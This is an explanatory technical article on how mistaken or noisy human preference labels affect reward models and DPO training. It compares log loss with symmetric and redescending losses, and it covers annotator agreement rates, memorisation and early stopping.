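# Choosing training losses that tolerate mistaken human feedback

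## How does a model learn from human feedback, and how often is that feedback wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots, using people's judgments of what the models write. It suits qualities such as helpfulness, which people recognise easily but struggle to spell out as a rule. But people sometimes judge wrongly, and the model learns from those mistakes too. How much it learns from them depends partly on the loss function, the formula that determines how each judgment changes the model. Some loss functions let a single wrong judgment change the model a lot, while others greatly limit its effect but have drawbacks of their own.

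The supervisor is whoever or whatever supplies the judgments: one person, a group of paid annotators, or another model.

### From a click to a trained model

Most feedback comes as comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic gathered its HH ("helpful and harmless") data. For the helpfulness part, a crowdworker chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. Suppose the worker asks how American presidential elections work. Reply a explains the electoral college, reply b is vague, and the worker clicks on a, which becomes the label. The clean label is the one a faultless supervisor would give, and the noisy label is the one the interface recorded. In this example both are a, but they would differ if the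 worker had clicked on b by mistake.

A reward model is a network that reads a question with a reply and returns a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts a pair of scores into a probability:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The probability the model assigns to a click depends only on the margin, z, which is the score of the reply labelled better minus the score of the other. If r(a) = 2.0 and r(b) = 0.5, a click on a has a margin of 1.5 and a probability of 82%. A mistaken click on b has a margin of −1.5 and a probability of 18%.

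Training measures how badly the model did on each example, usually with log loss, −log σ(z), which is 0.20 for the correct click and 1.70 for the slip. The risk is the expected loss over all the comparisons that might come up, and the average loss over the training set estimates it. Gradient descent lowers that average in small steps. Each step involves calculating how the loss would change if each of the network's internal numbers moved slightly, then moving them all in the direction that reduces it. The calculation is the same whether or not a click is a mistake, so a click on a raises r(a) and lowers r(b), and a slip onto b does the reverse.

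The reward model then stands in for the annotators. A second model, the policy (π), writes replies, and reinforcement learning trains it to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the question, y is a reply the policy wrote, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy, and β sets the price of drifting.

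Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the objective above gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Taking logarithms and solving for r yields the identity that Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, take as their starting point:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

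Z(x) depends only on the question, so it cancels when one reply's score is subtracted from another's. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the policy's implicit reward. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so any loss that is a function of the margin z works for both reward models and DPO. For example, if β = 0.1 and the policy makes the chosen reply twenty times as likely as the reference copy did, and the rejected reply half as likely, the margin is about 0.37.

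### Four kinds of mistake

The flip rate, ε, is the probability that a recorded two-way label is the opposite of the clean label. The choice of loss depends on how ε varies from one comparison to the next.

In the simplest case, annotators misclick now and then, and every comparison has the same chance of being reversed. Researchers like these uniform random flips because they make the algebra easy and are simple to create in experiments by reversing a fixed share of a dataset's comparisons.

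The flip rate can also depend on the class, meaning the clean label. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), people re-labelled CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tended to favour "automobile" over "truck" and "horse" over "deer". Similarly, an annotator who favours the reply on the left errs more often when the better reply is on the right.

Annotators also make mistakes when two replies are close in quality, so the flip rate depends on the individual example. Zhu and colleagues model this by assuming that each reply has a true score and that the annotator picks the better reply with probability σ(α · gap), where the gap is the difference between the two scores and α sets how well the annotator can tell the replies apart. With α = 1, a gap of 3 gives a flip rate of 5% and a gap of 0.2 gives one of 45%. Log loss handles these errors fairly well because they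 are exactly the kind the Bradley–Terry model describes. With enough data, the best-fitting scores are the true ones multiplied by α, which preserves every ranking.

Systematic errors recur on recognisable kinds of examples. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that longer answers look more helpful and that people prefer a fluent wrong answer. When two replies are simply close in quality, annotators still choose the better one more often than not, so a majority vote among enough of them recovers the correct label. But most annotators may prefer a reply with dead links, and a model can then learn that "links are good" just as it would learn a real pattern.

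People can also disagree honestly, without either being mistaken. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures a true label, and signal as disagreement rooted in people's beliefs and experience. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined which is more common. Not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about the better reply on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a public preference dataset, and on 24% of those in *HelpSteer2* (2024). Strong preferences on both sides were rarer, at 11% and 15%. The researchers sorted a sample of all the disputed pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was a cause in 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs. One pair, for example, compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word one on whether a gold or a silver necklace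 makes the better gift. Factual errors or broken output in a reply, which one annotator may have missed, were a cause in 14% and 24%.

The necklace has no obvious clean label. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues assume that such a label generally exists, and they infer it from the votes while estimating how reliable each annotator is. This assumption makes sense when an annotator has misread the question, but on matters of taste or value it can lead the method to treat a minority view as an error, which is a systematic mistake.

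### How often annotators agree

Researchers seldom have clean labels, so most report agreement, which is how often two people pick the same reply. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), people picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors compared answers to a much broader range of requests. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, and in another round gave one overall preference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected votes on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions.

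| Source | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | two labelers | 72% |
| | two researchers | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | two labelers who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| | two labelers who did not | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | a crowdworker and a researcher | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | two crowdworkers, on helpfulness | 69.0% |
| | two crowdworkers, on safety | 66.5% |
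| | two crowdworkers, on overall preference | 61.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | two labelers, leaving out ties | 81% |
| | two labelers, counting ties | 63% |

Agreement rates depend a lot on how hard the comparison is. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries, 80% on the easiest, and 95% after discussing a pair. How ties are treated matters at least as much. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing machine-generated research ideas gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time but picked opposite winners in only 10% of cases.

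### Where the 20–40% figure comes from

Papers on noisy preferences often cite an error rate of 20–40%. For instance, *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) states that this share of open-source preference data "is corrupted by noise". One of its sources is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). Only one row in that paper's table of noise rates is about human annotators, and it gives a rate of 19–37% on MT-Bench, credited to Zheng and colleagues. The other rows are about AI judges and reward models.

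The human figures of 19% and 37% are rates of disagreement between annotators, not error rates. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement of 81% without ties and 63% with them, and subtracting those from 100 evidently produced the two figures. The higher one therefore includes cases where one person called a tie and the other did not. The range that Gao and colleagues give for AI judges on MT-Bench, 15–34%, matches GPT-4's 85% and 66% agreement with people in the same way. Gao and colleagues also mistakenly describe the annotators as crowd workers. They were 58 people, mostly graduate students, and Zheng and colleagues count them all as experts.

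The noise rate is worth estimating accurately because the damage grows faster than the noise. Gao and colleagues used DPO to train a small model (770 million parameters) on deliberately corrupted labels, then measured how often its output beat the starting model's. Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Uniform flips and close-call flips did about equal harm at the same rate. The experiment included no systematic errors of the dead-link kind.

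### From agreement to error rates

How much error does a given level of agreement imply? Suppose that every comparison has a clean label and that two annotators err independently, each with flip rate ε. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

A = (1 − ε)² + ε²

If every comparison has the same chance of error, 73% agreement implies an error rate of about 16%, and 81% agreement implies about 11%. If instead 54% of comparisons are coin tosses and the rest are obvious, agreement is again 73%, but the error rate is 27%. As long as errors are independent and no comparison is worse than a coin toss, the error rate lies between the value for equally hard comparisons and the disagreement rate. Using the disagreement rate as the error rate therefore assumes the worst case.

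The summarization data help to narrow the range. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting would not have raised agreement if all the mistakes came from comparisons where labelers chose at random. If mistakes were equally likely on every comparison, and researchers made them as often as labelers, agreement would have risen to about 78%. Many of the mistakes in that dataset therefore look like the kind that voting can fix, although these percentages are uncertain by a few points.

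Both assumptions can fail. Annotators who share a bias can agree and still be wrong, so even perfect agreement is compatible with any error rate. Annotators can also disagree because their tastes differ, without anyone being wrong, so disagreement can overstate the error rate.

Filtering also makes agreement between annotators harder to interpret. Cohen's kappa measures agreement from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement. In *HelpSteer2*, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control that included keeping only the three annotations most in agreement out of up to five. Zhang, Wang and colleagues restored all the annotations, derived preferences from them, and got 0.389. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, where they kept the three closest annotations and discarded samples on which even those three were far apart. Stricter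 recruitment may have helped, but removing annotations that disagree raises agreement whether or not the remaining labels are correct.

### Newer measurements

Asking the same person twice removes differences of taste between people as a source of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot replies again after three days and chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample was small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change of mind. Still, if people repeat their own judgments only about two-thirds of the time, different people can't be expected to agree more often than that.

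Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched existing datasets for near-identical items that the same annotator had scored more than once. In PRISM, which uses a 100-point scale, they counted a gap of 15 points or more as a contradiction. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The median annotator's contradiction rate was 56.4%, but the rate over all such pairs together was only 19.9%. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent ones did, which suggests that inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that consistency checks can't detect an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative".

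*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref, where two of each judged every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Over the whole dataset, the reversal rate ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how ties are broken. The 9.2% is weaker evidence of a real difference between experts and crowdworkers than it may seem, because random mistakes could produce much of it. Ignoring ties, if every annotator independently chose the wrong response 16% of the time, the groups would still choose opposite winners on about 7% of the pairs where each group agreed internally.

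Labeling error can be measured directly when a dataset has clean labels. CIFAR-10 does, and a single person's label there was wrong 17–18% of the time, while a vote among three people was wrong 9% of the time. Choosing a wrong label whenever any of the three people gave one raised the error rate to 40%. All three figures come from the same people labeling the same pictures. Anthropic's HH data has no clean labels, but its error rate can be estimated with Hölder-DPO, a loss designed for flipped preferences.

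From this evidence, the random error rate for a single label from a paid annotator seems to be roughly 15% to 30%. The rate is higher than that for close calls and well below it for easy comparisons. Systematic errors add to this, and agreement rates don't measure them.

### What "tolerating mistakes" can mean

In the strictest of the three senses researchers use, a loss ℓ is noise-tolerant if the model that minimises its risk under noisy labels also minimises its risk under clean ones. If z is the margin for the clean label and labels are flipped at rate ε, the expected loss on a comparison is (1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · ℓ(−z). The loss meets this definition if the second term doesn't move the minimum. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss that cancels the effect of random flips on average. Guarantees about the minimum assume plenty of data and training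 that reaches it.

Someone with a real dataset may care more about limiting the influence of any one label. The gradient weight, which is the negative of the derivative of the loss with respect to z, measures that influence. If the weight has a cap, or shrinks when the model strongly disagrees with a label, one misclick cannot change the scores much. Zhu and colleagues derive a similar rule for the tokens, or word fragments, of each reply. The weight they give a token falls exponentially with the flip rate multiplied by the size of the token's gradient, so a token counts least when its label is doubtful and its gradient is large. Even with such limits, mistaken labels can change which model minimizes the loss, because many small errors in the same direction add up.

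The remaining sense is accuracy on new examples after training on a finite, noisy dataset. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* provides guarantees of this type for mislabeled and uncertain comparisons. Even if a loss has its minimum in the right place, the model can need far more data or far longer training to get near it. In the extreme case of a loss that returns the same number for every prediction, flipped labels don't change which model is best, because all models tie, and no label affects training, but the model learns nothing.

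## Why does the standard loss learn the supervisor's mistakes?

Reward models and DPO normally train with log loss. With unlimited data and a model that could represent any pattern, randomly flipped labels would lower the model's confidence without changing which reply it prefers. In practice, data is finite and models can't represent every pattern, and either limit can let mistaken labels change which reply the model prefers.

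### Unlimited data and an unrestricted model

Take a large group of comparisons that look the same to the model, and suppose the clean label favours reply a in a share p = 0.9 of them. Annotators then reverse each label with probability ε = 0.2. The share of recorded labels that favour a is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If z is the model's margin for a over b, its expected log loss on the group is −q log σ(z) − (1 − q) log σ(−z). The derivative with respect to z is σ(z) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(z) = q, and the model learns a probability of 0.74. Statisticians call a loss proper if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability matches the actual frequency. Log loss is proper, so minimizing it fits the model to the frequency in the recorded labels, which include the supervisor's mistakes.

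The margin equals the log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), which fall from 2.20 with clean labels to 1.05 with noisy ones. The ranking survives, because the formula for q rearranges to

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

When ε is below ½, q is on the same side of ½ as p, so uniform flips alone don't cause a model that minimizes log loss to rate the wrong answer as more likely.

Flipped labels push the learned margins closer together. If a fraction ε = 0.2 of labels are flipped at random, the probability q that a label favors a given response can't exceed 0.8, so no margin can exceed 1.39, however clear the preference. A clean probability of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.60, which the flips shrink to 1.35, only 0.30 above the 1.05 for a clean probability of 0.9.

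*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the reward model puts all replies in their true order, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective earns more true reward than the reference copy. The smaller margins still keep that policy closer to the reference copy. With β = 0.5, it multiplies the odds of a over b by 81 if the labels are clean and by 8 if they are noisy. A lower β would make up some of the difference, but no single value would make up all of it, because flips shrink large margins more than small ones.

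Errors on close calls are milder still. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analysed how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons when its KL divergence from the reference may not exceed K. The gain grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller. The same law holds whether annotators always pick the better reply or err at the Bradley–Terry rate. Their proof scores each reply in a set by its share of wins when every pair is compared once. As the set grows, the top-scoring reply gets closer in quality to the best one.

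### When the model is too simple

In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (2010), Long and Servedio showed how badly log loss can fail when the model can't represent every pattern. They studied boosting, a method that adds up the weighted votes of simple classifiers. Their theorem covers every convex potential, meaning a smooth, convex loss that never rises with the margin, slopes downwards at a margin of zero and approaches zero at large margins. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists log loss and the exponential loss used by the boosting algorithm AdaBoost as examples. For any such loss and any flip rate between 0 and ½, Long and Servedio construct a dataset that boosting classifies perfectly after training on clean labels but gets half wrong after training on noisy ones.

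The dataset has four examples, all with a positive clean label. The model computes a weighted sum of its two inputs, with weights α₁ and α₂. γ is a small positive number.

| Example | Inputs | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | (1, 0) | α₁ |
| Puller | (γ, 5γ) | γ(α₁ + 5α₂) |
| Two identical penalizers | (γ, −γ) | γ(α₁ − α₂) |

A positive α₁ with α₂ = 0 classifies every example correctly, and with clean labels training can keep raising α₁. Flipped labels limit α₁, because a flipped copy of the large-margin example has a loss of roughly α₁. The other three scores then stay close to zero. Raising α₂ now lowers the total loss, since it raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's. With γ = 0.05 and a flip rate of 20%, log loss is lowest at about α₁ = 1.64 and α₂ = 2.60. Both penalizers then score −0.05, so the model misclassifies them. Long and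 Servedio describe this as a choice between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses. They also prove that neither stopping early nor capping the total size of the weights prevents the failure.

The failure requires a simple model as well as noise and a convex loss, though people often shorten the result to "noise defeats convex losses". Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, point out that the noisy probability of a positive label in this dataset is 1 − ε, which is above ½, so a model that matched it would make no mistakes. Their boosting algorithm, which works with decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other flexible models, learns the best predictor from the same data at any noise level below ½. The published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), attributes the failure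 to linear models rather than to the loss or the algorithm.

A neural reward model is far more flexible than a weighted sum of two inputs, but it still gives each reply a single score, so every margin must be a difference between two scores. Uniform flips generally produce probabilities that no set of scores can match. Suppose four replies, A, B, C and D, have true scores of 6, 4, 2 and 0, and annotators compare A with D, B with C, and C with D. The true margins are 6, 2 and 2. With a flip rate of 20%, training with log loss gives margins of 1.38, 0.99 and 0.99. The model then scores A 1.38 above D and B 1.97 above D, so it prefers B to A even with unlimited data from these three comparisons. Enough direct comparisons of A with B would correct the order. If annotators compared all pairs equally often, the model would rank replies by their expected number of wins, and uniform flips don't change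 that order.

### When the data are finite

Most comparisons in a preference dataset have only one label, so each records a click on a or a click on b, not the frequency of 0.74. A network large enough to set each margin separately can keep lowering its log loss by raising the margin in favor of every recorded choice, including the mistaken ones.

Research from 2017, recounted in *ChronoSelect* (2025), found that deep networks can memorise a whole dataset of randomly assigned labels, but that when only some labels are wrong, they learn the common pattern first and the exceptions later. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) shows both stages in a network trained on synthetic data. The network's agreement with the wrong labels first drops to zero, then gradually climbs as it memorises them.

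In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured the harm from wrong labels in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They replaced a share of the training labels with randomly chosen wrong digits and tested the networks on correct labels.

| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of the best accuracy | Accuracy after 200 epochs |
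|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 20.0% |

With 40% wrong labels, the networks gave the correct digit for 96% of the mislabelled training images at epoch 5, but by epoch 200 they gave the wrong label for 98% of them. The high accuracy at 80% noise would not occur with two-way comparisons. With ten digits, the errors are spread over nine wrong answers, so the correct digit is still the most common label, but a two-way label carries no information at a flip rate of 50%.

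Early stopping works here because the errors follow no pattern. In another set of runs, Baygorrea and Gomes made every wrong label the next digit up. With 40% of labels wrong, the networks chose the next digit for about 19% of images after one epoch, whether or not those images were mislabelled. A consistent error is also a common pattern, so a network can learn it as early as it learns the correct labels.

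### Memorisation in language models

Language models show the same two stages. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on four-digit addition, with wrong answers for 5% of the sums. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After 5,000 steps, it began to memorise the wrong answers. It eventually reproduced them while still solving new sums almost perfectly, so memorising a few random errors did little harm. Its middle layers still computed the correct sums for the examples it had memorised.

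Higher noise rates do more damage. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained language models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using training data in which some of the labels were reversed.

| Model | Clean labels | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
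| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Llama-2 scores higher with 30% of the labels wrong than with clean labels, so differences of a few points mean little. The drop at 40% is too large to dismiss. An unrestricted model with unlimited data would not have shown this drop, because most labels were still correct.

Reward models lose accuracy more gradually. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues found that a standard reward model's average accuracy fell from 72.4% to 67.8% when they flipped 20% of the preference labels, and to 63.4% when they flipped 40%. Some labels were already wrong before the flips. If 16% were, the total error rates would be about 30% and 43%.

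*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset, then compared its predictions for each pair of replies with and without that pair in the training data. The models got most pairs right after training on them, but they also got most of those right without having seen them. The pairs where training made a large difference often had a big gap between the user's ratings of the two replies. Log loss encourages this, because widening the margin on an easy pair always lowers the loss a little further. The models also memorised cases where a user had preferred a reply from a chatbot that usually lost. These preferences may be mistakes or well-founded exceptions, and the study doesn't separate the two.

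The pattern also appears in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained a language model with wrong reference answers for half its maths problems. Its true accuracy on the mislabelled problems first rose in step with its accuracy on the others, then fell behind. In this kind of training, a wrong reference answer actively misleads the model only if the model sometimes produces that answer, because otherwise no output is rewarded.

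### Does early stopping help?

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* gives a mathematical case for short training. It analyzes DPO and related methods when training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, and it assumes that the two kinds of example form separate clusters in the model's internal representation. Under these conditions, the error on new examples stays close to zero for flip rates up to a limit just below ½. The gap between that limit and ½ shrinks in proportion to √(log N / N) as the number of training examples, N, grows, and it is wider when the clusters are more diffuse.

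Networks don't always fit correct labels before wrong ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on modular arithmetic, using the whole dataset for every step instead of small batches. The networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones from the start, and the same happened with handwritten digits. The arithmetic networks had also learned the rule, because even with 80% wrong labels, keeping only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights brought accuracy on new sums close to 100%.

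Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that large networks may not need early stopping. They trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, using a training set in which 20% of the pictures were cars with random labels. Small and shallow networks became worse at this task as they memorised the cars, but large, deep networks performed best after memorising every car. The result was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead, where they would seem more harmful.

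Early stopping is therefore most useful for smaller models and high noise rates. If every label is flipped with the same probability ε, a held-out set of noisy labels is enough to choose when to stop. A model with true accuracy A agrees with a share ε + (1 − 2ε)A of those labels, so the step with the highest agreement is also the most accurate one, apart from sampling error. This method fails when annotators share a bias, because agreement also rises as the model learns the bias.

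### How hard each label pulls

Models trained with log loss memorise errors because of its gradient weight, which is how strongly a single label pulls on the model. This weight equals σ(−z). DPO normally uses the logistic loss, which is log loss for two classes. Two of its variants, SLiC and IPO, use the hinge and squared losses respectively.

| Loss | Formula | Weight at z = 4 | Weight at z = 0 | Weight at z = −4 |
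|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.018 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | (z − ½)² | −7 | 1 | 9 |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp | (1 − z)/2, kept between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^z) | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 |

Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies all its weights, so the pattern along each row matters more than the differences between rows. The squared loss has a negative weight when the margin exceeds ½, so it pulls the margin back down. The last three losses are symmetric, which gives them a special tolerance of uniform flips. The ramp and sigmoid losses are also redescending, meaning their weight falls towards zero as the model disagrees more strongly with a label.

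Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, and a model has learned the common pattern and gives every correct reply a margin of 4. Log loss then gives each correct label a weight of 0.018 and each wrong one a weight of 0.98. The wrong labels therefore supply 93% of the total weight, up from 20% at the start of training, when all margins were near zero. Under the sigmoid loss, they supply 20% at both points.

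Boosting shows the same imbalance. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) examines a larger version of Long and Servedio's problem after 100 rounds of boosting with log loss. Mislabelled examples that should have been easy had weights close to one, while each penalizer had only a small weight.

These differences matter only once margins are large. At the margin of 0.37 from the earlier DPO example, a correct label has a logistic weight of 0.41 and a reversed one 0.59, so the two affect training almost equally. With β = 0.1, a margin of 4 requires the odds of the chosen reply over the rejected one to grow by a factor of e^40, but for two replies of 200 tokens each, this takes an average change of only about 10% in each token's probability. Still, a short DPO run may end before margins are large enough for a redescending loss to behave much differently.

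### Ignoring errors also means ignoring corrections

A loss function depends only on the margin, which doesn't directly show whether a label is right. A margin of −4 can mean that the annotator misclicked or that the model is badly wrong. Suppose a reward model has learned that links are good and scores a reply with dead links 4 points above a better one. If a careful annotator picks the better reply, that label has a weight of 0.98 under log loss but 0.018 under the sigmoid loss, which is 55 times smaller.

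The delay grows quickly with the size of the model's mistake. If a single margin moves at a speed equal to its gradient weight, going from −4 to 0 takes 5 units of training time under log loss and 63 under the sigmoid loss. Going from −8 to 0 takes 9 units under log loss and about 3,000 under the sigmoid loss. Doubling the sigmoid loss, so that both losses have the same weight at zero, halves its times, but starting from −8 still takes about 1,500 units. The ramp loss never corrects such a margin on its own, because its weight there is exactly zero. Training on other examples can still move the margin if they share features with this one.

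Filtering out labels to which the model assigns a low probability creates the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that mislabelled pairs tend to have a high loss, but that a reward model reinforces its existing errors when its own loss is used to select its training data. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would memorise difficult, controversial comparisons and handle the obvious ones by general rules. A redescending loss often gives those difficult comparisons less weight.

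Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on who is more often right, the model or the supervisor. Suppose the model's choice is correct with probability A, the label is wrong with probability ε, and the two err independently. Among the labels that contradict the model, the share that are mistakes is

εA / (εA + (1 − ε)(1 − A))

If annotators are wrong 20% of the time (ε = 0.2) and the model is right 95% of the time, 83% of the labels that contradict the model are mistakes, and giving those labels less weight mostly helps. If the model is right 80% of the time, as often as the annotators, 50% of the contradicting labels are mistakes. If it is right 70% of the time, 37% are mistakes, so a loss that gives contradicting labels less weight suppresses more corrections than errors.

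## Which losses are unaffected by random label flips?

With a symmetric loss, random flips don't change which model has the lowest risk, however simple the models are. A loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same number. The sigmoid loss is symmetric because its two values add up to 1 at every margin. The two values of log loss add up to 1.39 at a margin of zero and 4.04 at a margin of 4, so it isn't symmetric.

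### The proof for two labels

Let z be the margin for the clean label, so that a correct label costs ℓ(z) and a flipped one costs ℓ(−z). If ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K and every label has the same flip rate ε, then

noisy risk = (1 − ε) · E[ℓ(z)] + ε · E[ℓ(−z)]

= (1 − ε) · E[ℓ(z)] + ε · (K − E[ℓ(z)])

= (1 − 2ε) · clean risk + εK

When ε is below ½, the last line multiplies every model's clean risk by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so the models stay in the same order. For example, with the sigmoid loss and ε = 0.2, clean risks of 0.10 and 0.15 become 0.26 and 0.29. The proof makes no assumptions about what the models can represent, so it also covers the very simple models for which Long and Servedio showed that log loss can fail.

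*Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) showed that the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, tolerates uniform flips. Gradient descent can't minimise that loss because its slope is zero almost everywhere. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) proved the general result above, which covers smoother losses such as the sigmoid. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proved a converse, that only symmetric losses keep every pair of models in the same order at every flip rate below ½, if the comparison includes models whose scores are partly random.

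They also trained linear models on 800 examples from a version of Long and Servedio's dataset. At a flip rate of 40%, the hinge loss produced an average error rate of 42% on clean test labels. The unhinged loss, 1 − z, produced no errors.

Even with a symmetric loss, random flips increase the amount of data needed to compare two models. A flip rate of ε multiplies the gap between their risks by 1 − 2ε. Since sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, detecting the smaller gap takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many examples. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

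### Why log loss fails the test

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, prove that any loss splits into a symmetric part and a part that ignores the label, and that there is only one way to split it, apart from constants. For log loss with two labels, the split is

log(1 + e^(−z)) = −z/2 + ½ [log(1 + e^(−z)) + log(1 + e^z)]

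The first part of log loss is the unhinged loss, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The second part is the same for either label and grows as the margin moves away from zero, so it penalizes confident predictions. Flipping labels at random with probability ε multiplies the first part's risk by 1 − 2ε and doesn't change the second part's risk. Training with log loss on the flipped labels is therefore equivalent to training on clean labels with a heavier penalty on confidence, 1.67 times as heavy when ε = 0.2. The heavier penalty shrinks the margins, and in a model too simple to set each margin separately, it can push some to the wrong side of zero.

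The squared loss is an exception. Expanding (z − ½)² gives −z + z² + ¼. Random flips multiply the first term by 1 − 2ε, which scales the best margins by the same factor. If the set of models includes a rescaled copy of every model, the best model under noise is the best clean model with smaller scores, so the rankings don't change. Consistent with this, Manwani and Sastry found that squared error tolerates uniform flips but not other kinds.

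Log loss also becomes more tolerant when margins are small, because its penalty is nearly flat around zero. van Rooyen and colleagues proved that a strong enough penalty on the squared size of the weights makes a linear model trained with any smooth convex potential point in nearly the same direction as one trained with the unhinged loss. (Long and Servedio's result that limiting the weights doesn't help is about the sum of their absolute values.)

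### More labels and uneven flip rates

With k possible labels, a loss is symmetric if its values over all k labels add up to a constant, C. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the proof to this case. If a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other k − 1, then

noisy risk = (1 − εk/(k − 1)) · clean risk + εC/(k − 1)

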